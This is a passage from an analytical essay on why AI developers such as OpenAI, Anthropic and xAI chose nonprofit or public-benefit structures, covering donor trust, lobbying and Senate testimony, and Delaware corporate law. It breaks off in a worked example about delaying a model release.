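Coxon and Hubinger could both accept that Anthropic's founders were sincere and still disagree about whether to work for them. In Spence's model, an applicant only needs to know whether an employer is sincere. A safety-minded researcher also needs to know whether a sincere company can act safely while its rivals race, which no charter can show.

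David Robinson had a similar complaint about OpenAI. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he had worked there for three and a half years, written the safety reports for 12 launches, and blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. In an essay for The Atlantic published on October 3, he described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices. But he thought the company's rush between launches left too little room for care, and he wanted AI developers to plan as slowly and carefully as nuclear power plant operators do. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week,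 OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests.

Two resignations are little evidence of how many researchers have lost faith, and some of those who stayed may have lost it too. Coxon told Time magazine that many of his colleagues had accepted the race and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible. Such people might stay at any laboratory with good colleagues and enough computing power, whatever its legal form.

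On October 8 Bengio, who had helped OpenAI find its first researchers, asked safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. In *Bengio* (2026), he grants that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that their work is not slowing a dangerous race, and that shareholders, profit and competition constrain chief executives. He rejects each American company's belief that it must develop the technology first because only it will use it morally. If the researchers he addressed agree, a mission-bound structure no longer gives them much reason to choose one of these companies over another.

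Yoshua Bengio still expects safety-minded researchers to care about an employer's legal form. When recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that does not scheme against people, he told them that "we answer to no shareholders." Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he said he had a plan to secure billions more. OpenAI made much the same appeal in 2015, but it later took on investors because it needed billions of dollars.

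## Winning the trust of early donors

Researchers who join an AI laboratory soon see how it behaves and can leave if they dislike it, but donors see much less and usually can't get their money back. OpenAI paid its first researchers out of donations, so its founders had to persuade rich people to give millions of dollars for research meant to benefit everyone. An obvious first step was to promise that nobody would take the money for personal gain.

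### Why donors prefer a nonprofit

The law professor Henry Hansmann gave the standard account of this preference in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Someone who buys bread can taste it and switch bakers if it is bad. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* uses the example of famine relief abroad, where a donor pays for a stranger's meal and can't see whether it arrived. If he gave $100 to a for-profit relief company and it kept $60, he would probably never find out. Hansmann called this contract failure, because an ordinary contract does not protect a person who can't check what he paid for. The nondistribution constraint reduces the danger, since managers who can't keep the surplus have less reason to create one by sending less food.

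*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* objects that Hansmann's theory works much better for organizations that serve donors than for those that serve customers. OpenAI had donors and no products in its first years, so the theory should apply to it even if this objection is right.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, asked why a founder would accept the constraint, even if he cared only about himself. In their model he collects the money first and chooses the quality of the work afterwards, and no court can verify that quality. Poor work saves him money but costs him something in reputation or conscience. A nonprofit founder can still spend the surplus on perquisites, such as a better office or longer vacations, but a dollar of perquisites is worth only *d* to him, which is less than a dollar of cash. If each missing unit of quality costs him *b* in reputation,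 he keeps improving the work until

for-profit: marginal cost = *b*

nonprofit: *d* × marginal cost = *b*.

Since *d* is below 1, the nonprofit founder does better work.

Suppose that quality *q* costs *q*²/2 to produce, so the marginal cost is *q*. The ideal quality is 3, and a founder loses *b* = 1 in reputation for each unit that is missing. A nonprofit founder values a surplus at *d* = 0.5 of its worth in cash. The for-profit founder then stops at a quality of 1 and the nonprofit founder at 2. Buyers would pay 12 for the ideal quality, and 4 less for each unit they expect to be missing. They can predict each founder's choice, so they pay the for-profit founder 4 and the nonprofit founder 8. After costs, the for-profit founder keeps 3.5 in cash and loses 2 in reputation, which leaves him 1.5. The nonprofit founder has a surplus of 6, which is worth 3 to him, and loses 1 in reputation.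 That leaves him 2, so in this example a founder does better by giving up the right to profit.

| What buyers would pay | For-profit founder's gain | Nonprofit founder's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 12, less 4 per missing unit | 1.5 | 2 |
| 12, less 1 per missing unit | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 24, less 4 per missing unit | 13.5 | 8 |

If buyers care little about hidden quality, the founder should choose an ordinary company. He should also choose one if the product becomes valuable enough, even though buyers distrust him as much as before, because in a nonprofit he would enjoy only half of a much larger surplus. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore expect very profitable firms not to be nonprofits.

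In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, an unrestricted gift to an ordinary company makes its owner richer without changing his choice of quality. In a nonprofit, the same gift pays for perquisites. The founder values these less the more he has, so the gift gives him less reason to cut corners to pay for more. If the organization has plenty of other income, he already has less reason to do so, and Glaeser and Shleifer predict that gifts will fall one-for-one as such income grows. They add that the promise is worthless if the founder can collect the money, convert the organization into a company and take the profits, which matters a great deal for OpenAI.

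### What OpenAI's donors gave

The $1 billion that OpenAI's backers pledged at its launch was Musk's idea. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million until Musk told them to name a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless." He offered to cover whatever nobody else provided. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

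The nonprofit received about a seventh of the announced sum. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) reports $137 million in cash donations, plus at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google in cloud computing credits and discounts. Tax filings show a similar amount of cash, $133.2 million through 2021, according to TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy*. YC Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI had named as a backer, gave nothing. Altman lent OpenAI $3.75 million and then forgave the loan.

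The best figure for Musk's own contribution to OpenAI is roughly $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent. It comes from a ruling in his lawsuit against OpenAI, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In 2023 Musk said he had given $100 million, then lowered the figure to about $50 million, while the news site TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million to him in official filings, according to The Tribune's *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI*. His name probably appeared so rarely in the filings because he paid first through Y Combinator's charity and later through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose owners recommend where the money should go.

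As co-chair of the board, Musk could see far more than Hansmann's famine donor, but he had the same worry. In September 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit company, he refused to give more money until they committed to staying, and complained that he might be "providing free funding for you to create a startup." His motives were mixed, since by OpenAI's account he wanted a majority of the shares in any such company. But six months later Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had a similar concern, though he had no donation at stake. After Altman described his commercial plans to Microsoft, Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had paid to gather researchers for an open project so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back."

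Altman later testified that OpenAI was left "on a shoestring" when Musk stopped his quarterly payments. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries for a while. *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, an item in The Verge's trial coverage, reports that OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million. It lists Hoffman's foundation, Good Ventures (the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz) and Alameda Research (Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency trading firm) among the major donors.

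The nonprofit form helped OpenAI raise a large sum for a laboratory with nothing to sell. But by 2019 its founders thought building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than 70 times all the cash donors ever gave. Once the capped-profit arm could take investments, donations nearly stopped, and the nonprofit received $3,066 in 2021. Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts this drop in donations, although OpenAI may simply have stopped asking for them.

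### Donors who wanted influence

Open Philanthropy made one of OpenAI's largest gifts mainly for the chance to influence its approach to safety, and the promise not to distribute profit had little to do with it. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund the grantmaker, which in March 2017 recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years, more than a fifth of the cash donations OpenAI eventually received. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked only about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger arrangement. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges" on the partnership, and above all on the chance to influence OpenAI's safety work.

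Open Philanthropy wanted to get close to industry organizations that were trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit best. Google owned DeepMind and ran it for profit, so the nonprofit form can't have been a requirement. Open Philanthropy also had other ways to judge the people at OpenAI. Two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked there. They shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

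A critical post on LessWrong, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, described Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as the purchase of a board seat. But a commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* remembered that Altman was happy to have Open Philanthropy join and didn't need to sell anything to get the money. On either account, the donor received a board seat, which is much more specific than a promise about profits.

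Influence and assurance are hard to separate, however. Glaeser and Shleifer think donors make ideal nonprofit directors because they want the money to serve the organization's purpose and will limit perks. Karnofsky could have done that too, but Open Philanthropy said it planned for him to encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. That meant trying to influence what OpenAI did, which is a different job from making sure nobody misused the money.

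Such arguments mattered because OpenAI's intended beneficiary was humanity. Nobody in 2017 could measure the benefit of an AI laboratory the way an inspector can count the sacks of grain that reach a famine, and well-informed people disagreed about what would even be beneficial. For example, OpenAI had initially stressed that AI should be widely distributed. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks, or might increase them because some breakthroughs could need to stay secret. A donor could therefore have checked all of OpenAI's spending without learning whether the money was making the world safer.

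Contract failure is unusually severe in such a case, but the nondistribution constraint does little to remedy it. The constraint keeps founders from paying themselves dividends, but it doesn't prevent waste or honest mistakes in strategy. *Agents Without Principals* points out that a nonprofit may spend more on inefficiency, or on projects its donors wouldn't choose, than a company would have paid its shareholders. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies. OpenAI's donors were probably relying on what they knew about its founders at least as much as on its legal form.

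### Anthropic's backers bought shares

When Anthropic's founders needed money in 2021, they offered shares to people who might otherwise have donated. Their first round raised $124 million that May, nearly as much as OpenAI's nonprofit had collected in cash in its whole history. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on AI risk, led the round, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led the next one, which raised $580 million in April 2022. Moskovitz's foundation and Bankman-Fried's trading firm had both given money to OpenAI's nonprofit, but Anthropic was a company that could legally pay its investors dividends.

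This doesn't refute Hansmann's theory, which claims that people who care about a mission won't give money to a profit-seeking company, not that they will never trust one. Suppose Tallinn had paid $10 million for shares that he expected to be worth $9 million. Only $1 million would have been a gift to the mission, so only a tenth of his money would have depended on a promise he couldn't check. If Anthropic later put profit before safety, the shares might gain value, and he could sell them and give the proceeds to another cause. That would be little consolation if the company caused a catastrophe, but a donor to OpenAI would have had no shares to sell.

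The growing cost of AI is the simpler explanation. Two years before Anthropic's founding, the employees who would start it watched OpenAI conclude that gifts could not pay for its plans. Tallinn and the others might have donated $124 million if Anthropic had been a charity, but it is hard to believe anyone would have donated the $580 million that followed. Contract failure is therefore a bad explanation of Anthropic's choice in 2021, though a reasonable one of OpenAI's in 2015. It may still apply to laboratories that don't plan to sell shares, such as Bengio's LawZero, which relies partly on government funding. Glaeser and Shleifer expect governments that are bad at monitoring contracts to prefer nonprofits too.

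Tax savings are a possible alternative explanation for the early gifts. Donors to an American charity can deduct what they give from their taxable income, and in 2016 a donor in the top federal bracket could save almost $40 on a gift of $100. Economists disagree about how much this matters. In 2001, Glaeser and Shleifer argued that tax advantages were not essential, because charities such as the Sierra Club are older than the modern income tax, and because 55 percent of American donors lived in households earning less than $40,000, which gained little from the deduction. Writing alone in 2002, Glaeser gave tax more weight, holding that tax advantages "lie at the heart of many non-profits."

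The point about ordinary donors doesn't help much with OpenAI's donors, who were extremely rich and had good reason to care about a deduction. But a deduction only reduces the cost of giving. Donors who took it still ended up with less money than if they had given nothing, so they must have wanted something else as well. Moskovitz and Tallinn also bought shares in Anthropic, for which they got no deduction. Tax is therefore a weak reason to found an AI laboratory as a charity, though it is a good reason for someone who has already decided to give to do so through one.

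### Who can enforce the promise

Unlike shareholders, donors to a charity usually can't sue its directors, because American law traditionally makes the state attorney general responsible for holding a charity to its purpose. An attorney general oversees many charities and answers to voters, very few of whom donated to OpenAI.

OpenAI (2025) relied on this rule against Musk, arguing in an October court filing that he could not sue even if he had donated directly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed. California's Supreme Court had ruled in 1964 that other people with a special interest in a charitable trust could also sue, and in 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue over a heart surgery professorship it had funded at UCLA. Gonzalez Rogers also found that Musk had not lost his right to sue by giving through intermediaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last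 Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

Once he was allowed to sue, Musk still had to show that his gifts had created a charitable trust with a specific purpose that OpenAI was bound to respect. Legal experts told Fortune (2025) that this was debatable. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. His case failed, and few donors could afford to take one as far as he did. People without a donation to sue over could only ask officials to act, as the consumer group Public Citizen did in its *Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware eventually imposed conditions on the 2025 recapitalization, a decade after the first pledges.

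Such weak enforcement makes the nonprofit promise less risky for a founder who expects to break it. In March 2023 Musk asked about OpenAI's change into a profit-seeking business, "If this is legal, why doesn't everyone do it?" The question is fair, although Musk had himself considered a for-profit OpenAI. Conversion is harder than Musk implied, because a charity must legally receive fair value for what it gives up, but donors don't get their money back.

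OpenAI's donors protected themselves by paying in installments. Musk could stop his quarterly payments and did, and Open Philanthropy planned to review its grant every year. This protection works only while the organization needs the next installment. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the capped-profit arm, about seven times all the cash donors ever gave the nonprofit. OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into that arm, and Musk kept paying the office rent for another year.

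## Reassuring legislators and regulators

Donors lost their influence over OpenAI once investors were funding it, but legislators and regulators kept theirs. Like donors, they can't easily see what happens inside an AI laboratory, but they can pass laws. A company controlled by a charity, or with a public purpose in its charter, may hope they will decide that it needs less supervision than an ordinary company.

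### How a little restraint can head off a law

Companies in many industries have regulated themselves to keep governments from regulating them. The economics paper *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes an official of the home appliance makers' association who thought that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government."

In their model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organize and lobby for a stricter law. If they do, the firms lobby back and the government sets a standard. The firms then produce and sell their goods. Cutting pollution voluntarily can benefit firms because lobbying takes consumers time and money, so they will accept slightly smaller cuts than the law would have required.

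Suppose a campaign would win a law requiring 6 units of restraint, each worth 1 to the public and costing the firms 1. The campaign costs the public 2, so people end up 4 better off. If the firms voluntarily accept slightly more than 4 units, the law would add less than 2, and the campaign is no longer worth the trouble. The firms save almost 2, plus whatever they would have spent on lobbyists. In this simplified version, they have to offer just over

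restraint the law would bring − cost of campaigning for it.

If the campaign cost 7, nobody would start it, and the firms would have no reason to offer anything. If the campaign is very cheap, the firms may also decide against making an offer, because fighting the law may cost them less than offering enough to prevent it. On this theory, AI developers would adopt mission-bound structures when a law becomes a real threat and not before.

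The public doesn't necessarily lose from such a bargain. Maxwell and colleagues find that, under certain assumptions about lobbying, people who accept voluntary restraint do better than if they had fought for regulation. But this result assumes that the restraint is binding, as when a factory has already installed cleaner equipment. A corporate structure only changes who makes the decisions, so officials have to guess whether the decisions will change too.

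Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on 17 toxic chemicals that American law did not then regulate. Emissions of these chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. States with more conservation group members per person had lower emissions for the same value of goods, which suggests that firms cut emissions more where they feared regulation more. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* offers more direct evidence from experiments, in which modest voluntary programs made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

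AI developers are far from meeting that condition, because Google, Meta and most others never adopted a mission-bound structure. If Anthropic's trust persuaded Congress not to pass a law, Meta would benefit as much as Anthropic without adopting such a structure itself. A single company has a better reason to restrain itself if officials treat it more gently than its rivals. Innes and Sam (2008) list lighter scrutiny from regulators among the possible motives for voluntary pollution cuts, but in 2023 the United States had no AI inspectors, so it could not reward a developer with fewer inspections.

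### What company leaders told the Senate

On May 16, 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman emphasized OpenAI's structure in testimony before a Senate subcommittee. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) states near the top that a charity was the principal entity and fully controlled the business, that its directors had to serve its mission, that most of them were independent and held no shares, and that binding commitments capped profits. Altman wrote that this structure "ensures" that OpenAI stays focused on its mission. He added that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control the company. His brief dismissal that November showed that "ensures" was too strong.

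Altman told the senators in his opening statement that "we are governed by a nonprofit," and some of them were charmed. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Cory Booker called him "a bit of a unicorn" and asked him to explain why OpenAI was a nonprofit, so that people would understand it. John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the AI rules he had just proposed, and then whether he made a lot of money. When Altman said that he earned enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI, Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer.

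Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, was less impressed. He said big technology companies' preferred plan "boils down to trust us," and that OpenAI had become largely beholden to Microsoft.

Yet Altman proposed that the senators create a new agency to license the most powerful AI systems, with the power to revoke those licenses. He also proposed safety tests and independent audits. A company that expected its structure to spare it from oversight probably would not have suggested a regulator. The structure may instead have helped him be welcomed as an adviser on the rules, a role Kennedy came close to offering him during questioning.

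Dario Amodei made little use of a similar opportunity on July 25, 2023. His six-page *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023) mentions Anthropic's legal form once, in the sentence that introduces the company. It does not mention the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although Anthropic had created the trust's special shares two months earlier.

At a Senate hearing in July 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to explain "some of the structure of your company." Hawley was mainly interested in Google, which had reportedly invested $300 million for at least a tenth of Anthropic. Amodei replied that Google controlled no board seats (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He didn't mention the trust that would eventually elect most of the board, though it would have been an excellent answer. Anthropic may not have been ready to announce the trust, which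 it described publicly that September. Still, if the founders had designed it to reassure officials, Amodei would probably have brought it up.

Amodei also told the senators that "private action is not enough." He wanted new models to pass mandatory safety tests before release. He wrote that the tests might slow AI development substantially and that the slowdown might be necessary.

By May 8, 2025, when Altman testified at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race," he had almost stopped talking about OpenAI's structure. His written *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) says that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be," but it doesn't mention the nonprofit. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. When Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked about this, Altman said that "we never planned to have the nonprofit convert into anything," according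 to an exchange published by her office. This was true only in a narrow sense, since the December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control.

Altman told the same hearing that a PBC would help OpenAI raise capital "but still stick to our mission." Fortune (2025) noted that he said little about AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023. He seems to have tailored his description of OpenAI to his audience. The senators in 2023 regretted failing to regulate social media and wanted to know whom they could trust. The later hearing was about winning the AI race, so a charity with the power to slow OpenAI down was less of a selling point.

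### What the companies lobbied for

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms that have already restrained themselves oppose a new law more strongly, because each further unit of restraint costs more than the last. OpenAI's record fits this prediction much better than Anthropic's.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Scott Wiener, on August 21, 2024, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. The same day, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Anthropic had earlier pressed legislators to narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and it supported the bill only after they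 weakened it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

A milder California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of its own rules. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the New York law and asked for a national standard.

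OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed more sharply about federal preemption, in which a national rule overrides state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers who cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI rules. This was nearly a standard case of pre-emptive self-regulation, except that OpenAI was offering cooperation and not its corporate structure. That June, when Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed the freeze in a New York Times essay and asked for federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

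People at the two companies then paid for opposing campaigns. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes state AI laws and has spent money against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the State Assembly. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million that year. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI developers, their leaders and two prominent investors at more than $180 million. It treats the money as one industry's attempt to buy favorable policy and overlooks that some of these donors were working directly against each other.

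Direct lobbying is cheaper than adopting a mission-bound structure. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent a record $2.22 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times what it had spent before. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives these figures, along with about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. Companies without a mission-bound structure may need more lobbyists, but Google, Microsoft and Meta are also much larger and lobby on many other issues.

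Lobbying spending alone doesn't show what a company wanted. In POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), the head of an AI safety group complains that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation," though according to the same article, some companies favor more oversight.

### Why a company might want a law

Anthropic's support for binding laws is strong evidence that it did not build its structure to prevent them. It is weaker evidence of good intentions, because a law can help an established company by burdening its competitors. If a law required tests and reports that cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual AI sales would spend 0.2 percent of its sales on them, while one with $200 million would spend 10 percent. Innes and Sam mention raising rivals' costs as another possible motive for voluntary restraint, since a firm that already meets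 a high standard gains if the government imposes it on everyone.

Marcus warned the Senate in 2023 that regulation could favor large AI companies over small ones. Altman acknowledged the same risk, saying that regulation might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't," and he asked senators to focus the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. SB 53 largely follows that advice, since its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had published its own safety policy two years earlier, so the law required little new of it. The law therefore places the greatest burden on large competitors that had done less about safety.

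But a developer that sincerely feared a race would want the same law. Caution puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to be cautious too, and a company can't bind its rivals by making a promise of its own. Anthropic's lobbying is therefore not evidence of whether it is sincere or seeking a commercial advantage. Amodei's request at a 2023 hearing for tests that might slow the whole industry looks more sincere, although a company risks little by asking for a strict law that Congress is unlikely to pass. Hawley complained at the same hearing that the Senate talked a lot about regulating technology companies and did nothing.

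### A charity attracts supervision

A nonprofit parent is an odd choice for founders who want to avoid government intervention. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* could ask two attorneys general to stop OpenAI's restructuring because OpenAI was a charity. A similar letter about Meta would have had no legal basis. The attorneys general then obtained conditions that no ordinary AI developer had to accept. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) reports that one of them lets a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit halt the release of a model.

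An attorney general who supervises a charity has a narrower job than making AI safe. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because it has to disclose so little. Even if founders accepted an attorney general's supervision as less troublesome than a dedicated AI agency, they would still have chosen more official oversight than the law required, at a time when no such agency was on the way.

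As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic took on less oversight than a charity does, because attorneys general do not police its purpose as they do a charity's. The form is therefore better suited than a charity to impressing officials without giving them any power. Weiss advises policymakers not to be impressed by either form, and to look at who actually holds power in a company before they count on its structure to protect the public.

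### 2015 and after

The wish to reassure officials explains almost nothing about OpenAI's founding. In December 2015 no legislature was close to regulating advanced AI. Senator Ted Cruz held his first hearing on AI the following year, and Brockman testified there that human-level AI was probably 10 to 100 years away. In Maxwell and colleagues' terms, nobody was going to campaign for a law, so OpenAI had no need to restrain itself to prevent one. But companies sometimes restrain themselves without such a threat. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) notes that voluntary environmental agreements are fairly common where regulators pose little threat, and takes this as a sign that firms have other motives.

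This explanation fits Anthropic only slightly better. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so the founders could have anticipated a law when they planned the forerunner of their trust. But the draft mostly concerned particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and Anthropic did not yet have a product.

Politics is a good explanation of how OpenAI presented its structure from 2023 onward. The nonprofit already existed, and Altman lost nothing by mentioning it to senators. Politics may also have given OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to keep their structures, since publicly dropping one would have invited questions from officials. Any goodwill the structures earned was limited, and Anthropic still got into a dispute with the Pentagon despite the public purpose in its charter.

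Only xAI set up its structure from scratch in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI laws a real possibility. That timing would fit a wish to look responsible to officials. But xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, while California's legislature was debating SB 1047, and that August its founder, Elon Musk, said the state should probably pass the bill.

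## Giving directors legal room to put safety before profit

A public purpose in a company's charter changes what the directors may lawfully do, so it can be useful even if no one outside the company reads it. Suppose a board holds back a finished product because criminals might misuse it, and a shareholder sues the directors over the lost money. Lawyers recommend the public benefit corporation partly so that directors would win such a lawsuit.

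Anthropic gave this reason in 2023, writing that PBC status gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh a decision's effects on outsiders alongside the shareholders' financial interests, for example when deciding whether to deploy a particular AI system. Morley and colleagues describe adopting the form as the company's first step, before it added the trust. Two of them are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which explained the form's appeal to its clients in *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022). Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation ultimately have to promote stockholder value, while those of a PBC have to balance several interests instead.

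Anthropic published its explanation two years after it incorporated, but the reason is mundane enough to be plausible. The extra legal room matters more if an ordinary board would often lose a lawsuit over putting safety before profit.

### What an ordinary board may do

Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The court upholds their decision if it can find any rational business purpose for it. A shareholder can defeat the presumption by showing that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, were inadequately informed or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair.

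Under the rule, a board can give to charity or pay high wages if it can rationally expect the shareholders to benefit eventually, and it doesn't have to prove that they will.

The directors of craigslist, a website that runs most classified ads for free, reached the limits of that legal room. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the company, and eBay owned 28.4 percent. After eBay started a competing site, the two men took several measures against eBay in January 2008. eBay sued, and in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) Delaware's Court of Chancery treated two of the measures very differently.

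One measure was a staggered board, under which only one of the three directors would stand for election each year. This meant eBay could no longer elect a director on its own, but the court applied the business judgment rule and upheld it. The other was a "poison pill." If an outsider acquired 15 percent of craigslist, the other shareholders could buy new shares for almost nothing, which would shrink the outsider's stake. As a result, eBay couldn't sell all its shares to a single buyer.

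Directors can use a poison pill to protect their own jobs, so Delaware courts examine poison pills more closely than ordinary business decisions. Under a test from *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), the directors must show that they reasonably saw a threat to the company and responded in proportion. Newmark and Buckmaster said they wanted to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. The judge, William Chandler, admired their wish to serve communities but struck down the pill. He reasoned that they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money, so they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders.

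*The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) reports that many commentators took the ruling as proof that a for-profit company may pursue only shareholder wealth. But the facts were unusually bad for the directors. Chandler found that they had really wanted to punish eBay and had made no serious attempt to show that craigslist's culture increased its profits. Directors with good evidence of a danger would have a stronger case. In 1990 Delaware's courts had let Time's directors resist a takeover partly to protect the magazine's journalistic culture. Chandler acknowledged this, but he called it a "muted embrace" and held that such a culture must eventually produce value for shareholders.

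The law is strictest once a board decides to sell control of the company. Under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the directors must then seek the best price reasonably available. They cannot accept a lower offer on the grounds that the buyer would treat the public better. However, *Revlon* does not require a board to sell just because it receives a high offer.

### What the Delaware statute changes

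Section 362 of Delaware's statute defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. This definition easily covers making AI less dangerous.

Section 365(a) requires the board to balance shareholders, affected people and the public benefit, but it does not set how much weight each should get. A board could count a dollar of harm to the public as equal to a dollar of profit, or to ten cents of profit.

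Section 365(b) protects directors when someone objects to the balance they have struck. They meet their fiduciary duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." The company's public benefit also doesn't create a duty from its directors to the public. Someone harmed by an AI model might still sue the company over the injury, but can't sue its directors for striking the wrong balance.

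Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Under Section 365(c), a director with no conflict also doesn't act disloyally or in bad faith by failing to balance the required interests, unless the charter provides otherwise. This protects directors' own money, because Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A court could still order the board to change course.

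Section 367 limits who can sue over the balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth. According to H2O, shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary corporation face no such minimum.

Listing greatly lowers this barrier. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, so 2 percent was worth about $19 billion. Only the largest shareholders, or a big group of smaller ones, could have sued. Now that Anthropic trades publicly at about $1.5 trillion, $2 million of stock is enough to sue, or roughly one share in 750,000. Directors are still protected by section 365 but have lost most of the protection that section 367 gave them.

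### A three-month delay

Suppose an AI developer worth $200 billion is about to release a new model when its safety team finds that the model sometimes helps users plan cyberattacks. The board delays the release by three months to fix this, which costs the company $2 billion.

If the developer is an ordinary corporation, a shareholder can plead that the directors threw away $2 billion. But they read the safety team's report, considered the alternatives and had nothing to gain personally from waiting, so he has no obvious way around the business judgment rule. They can also defend the delay as good business. Suppose a disastrous attack would cost the company $40 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The delay pays for itself if it lowers the probability of a disaster by at least

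$2 billion ÷ $40 billion = 5 percentage points.

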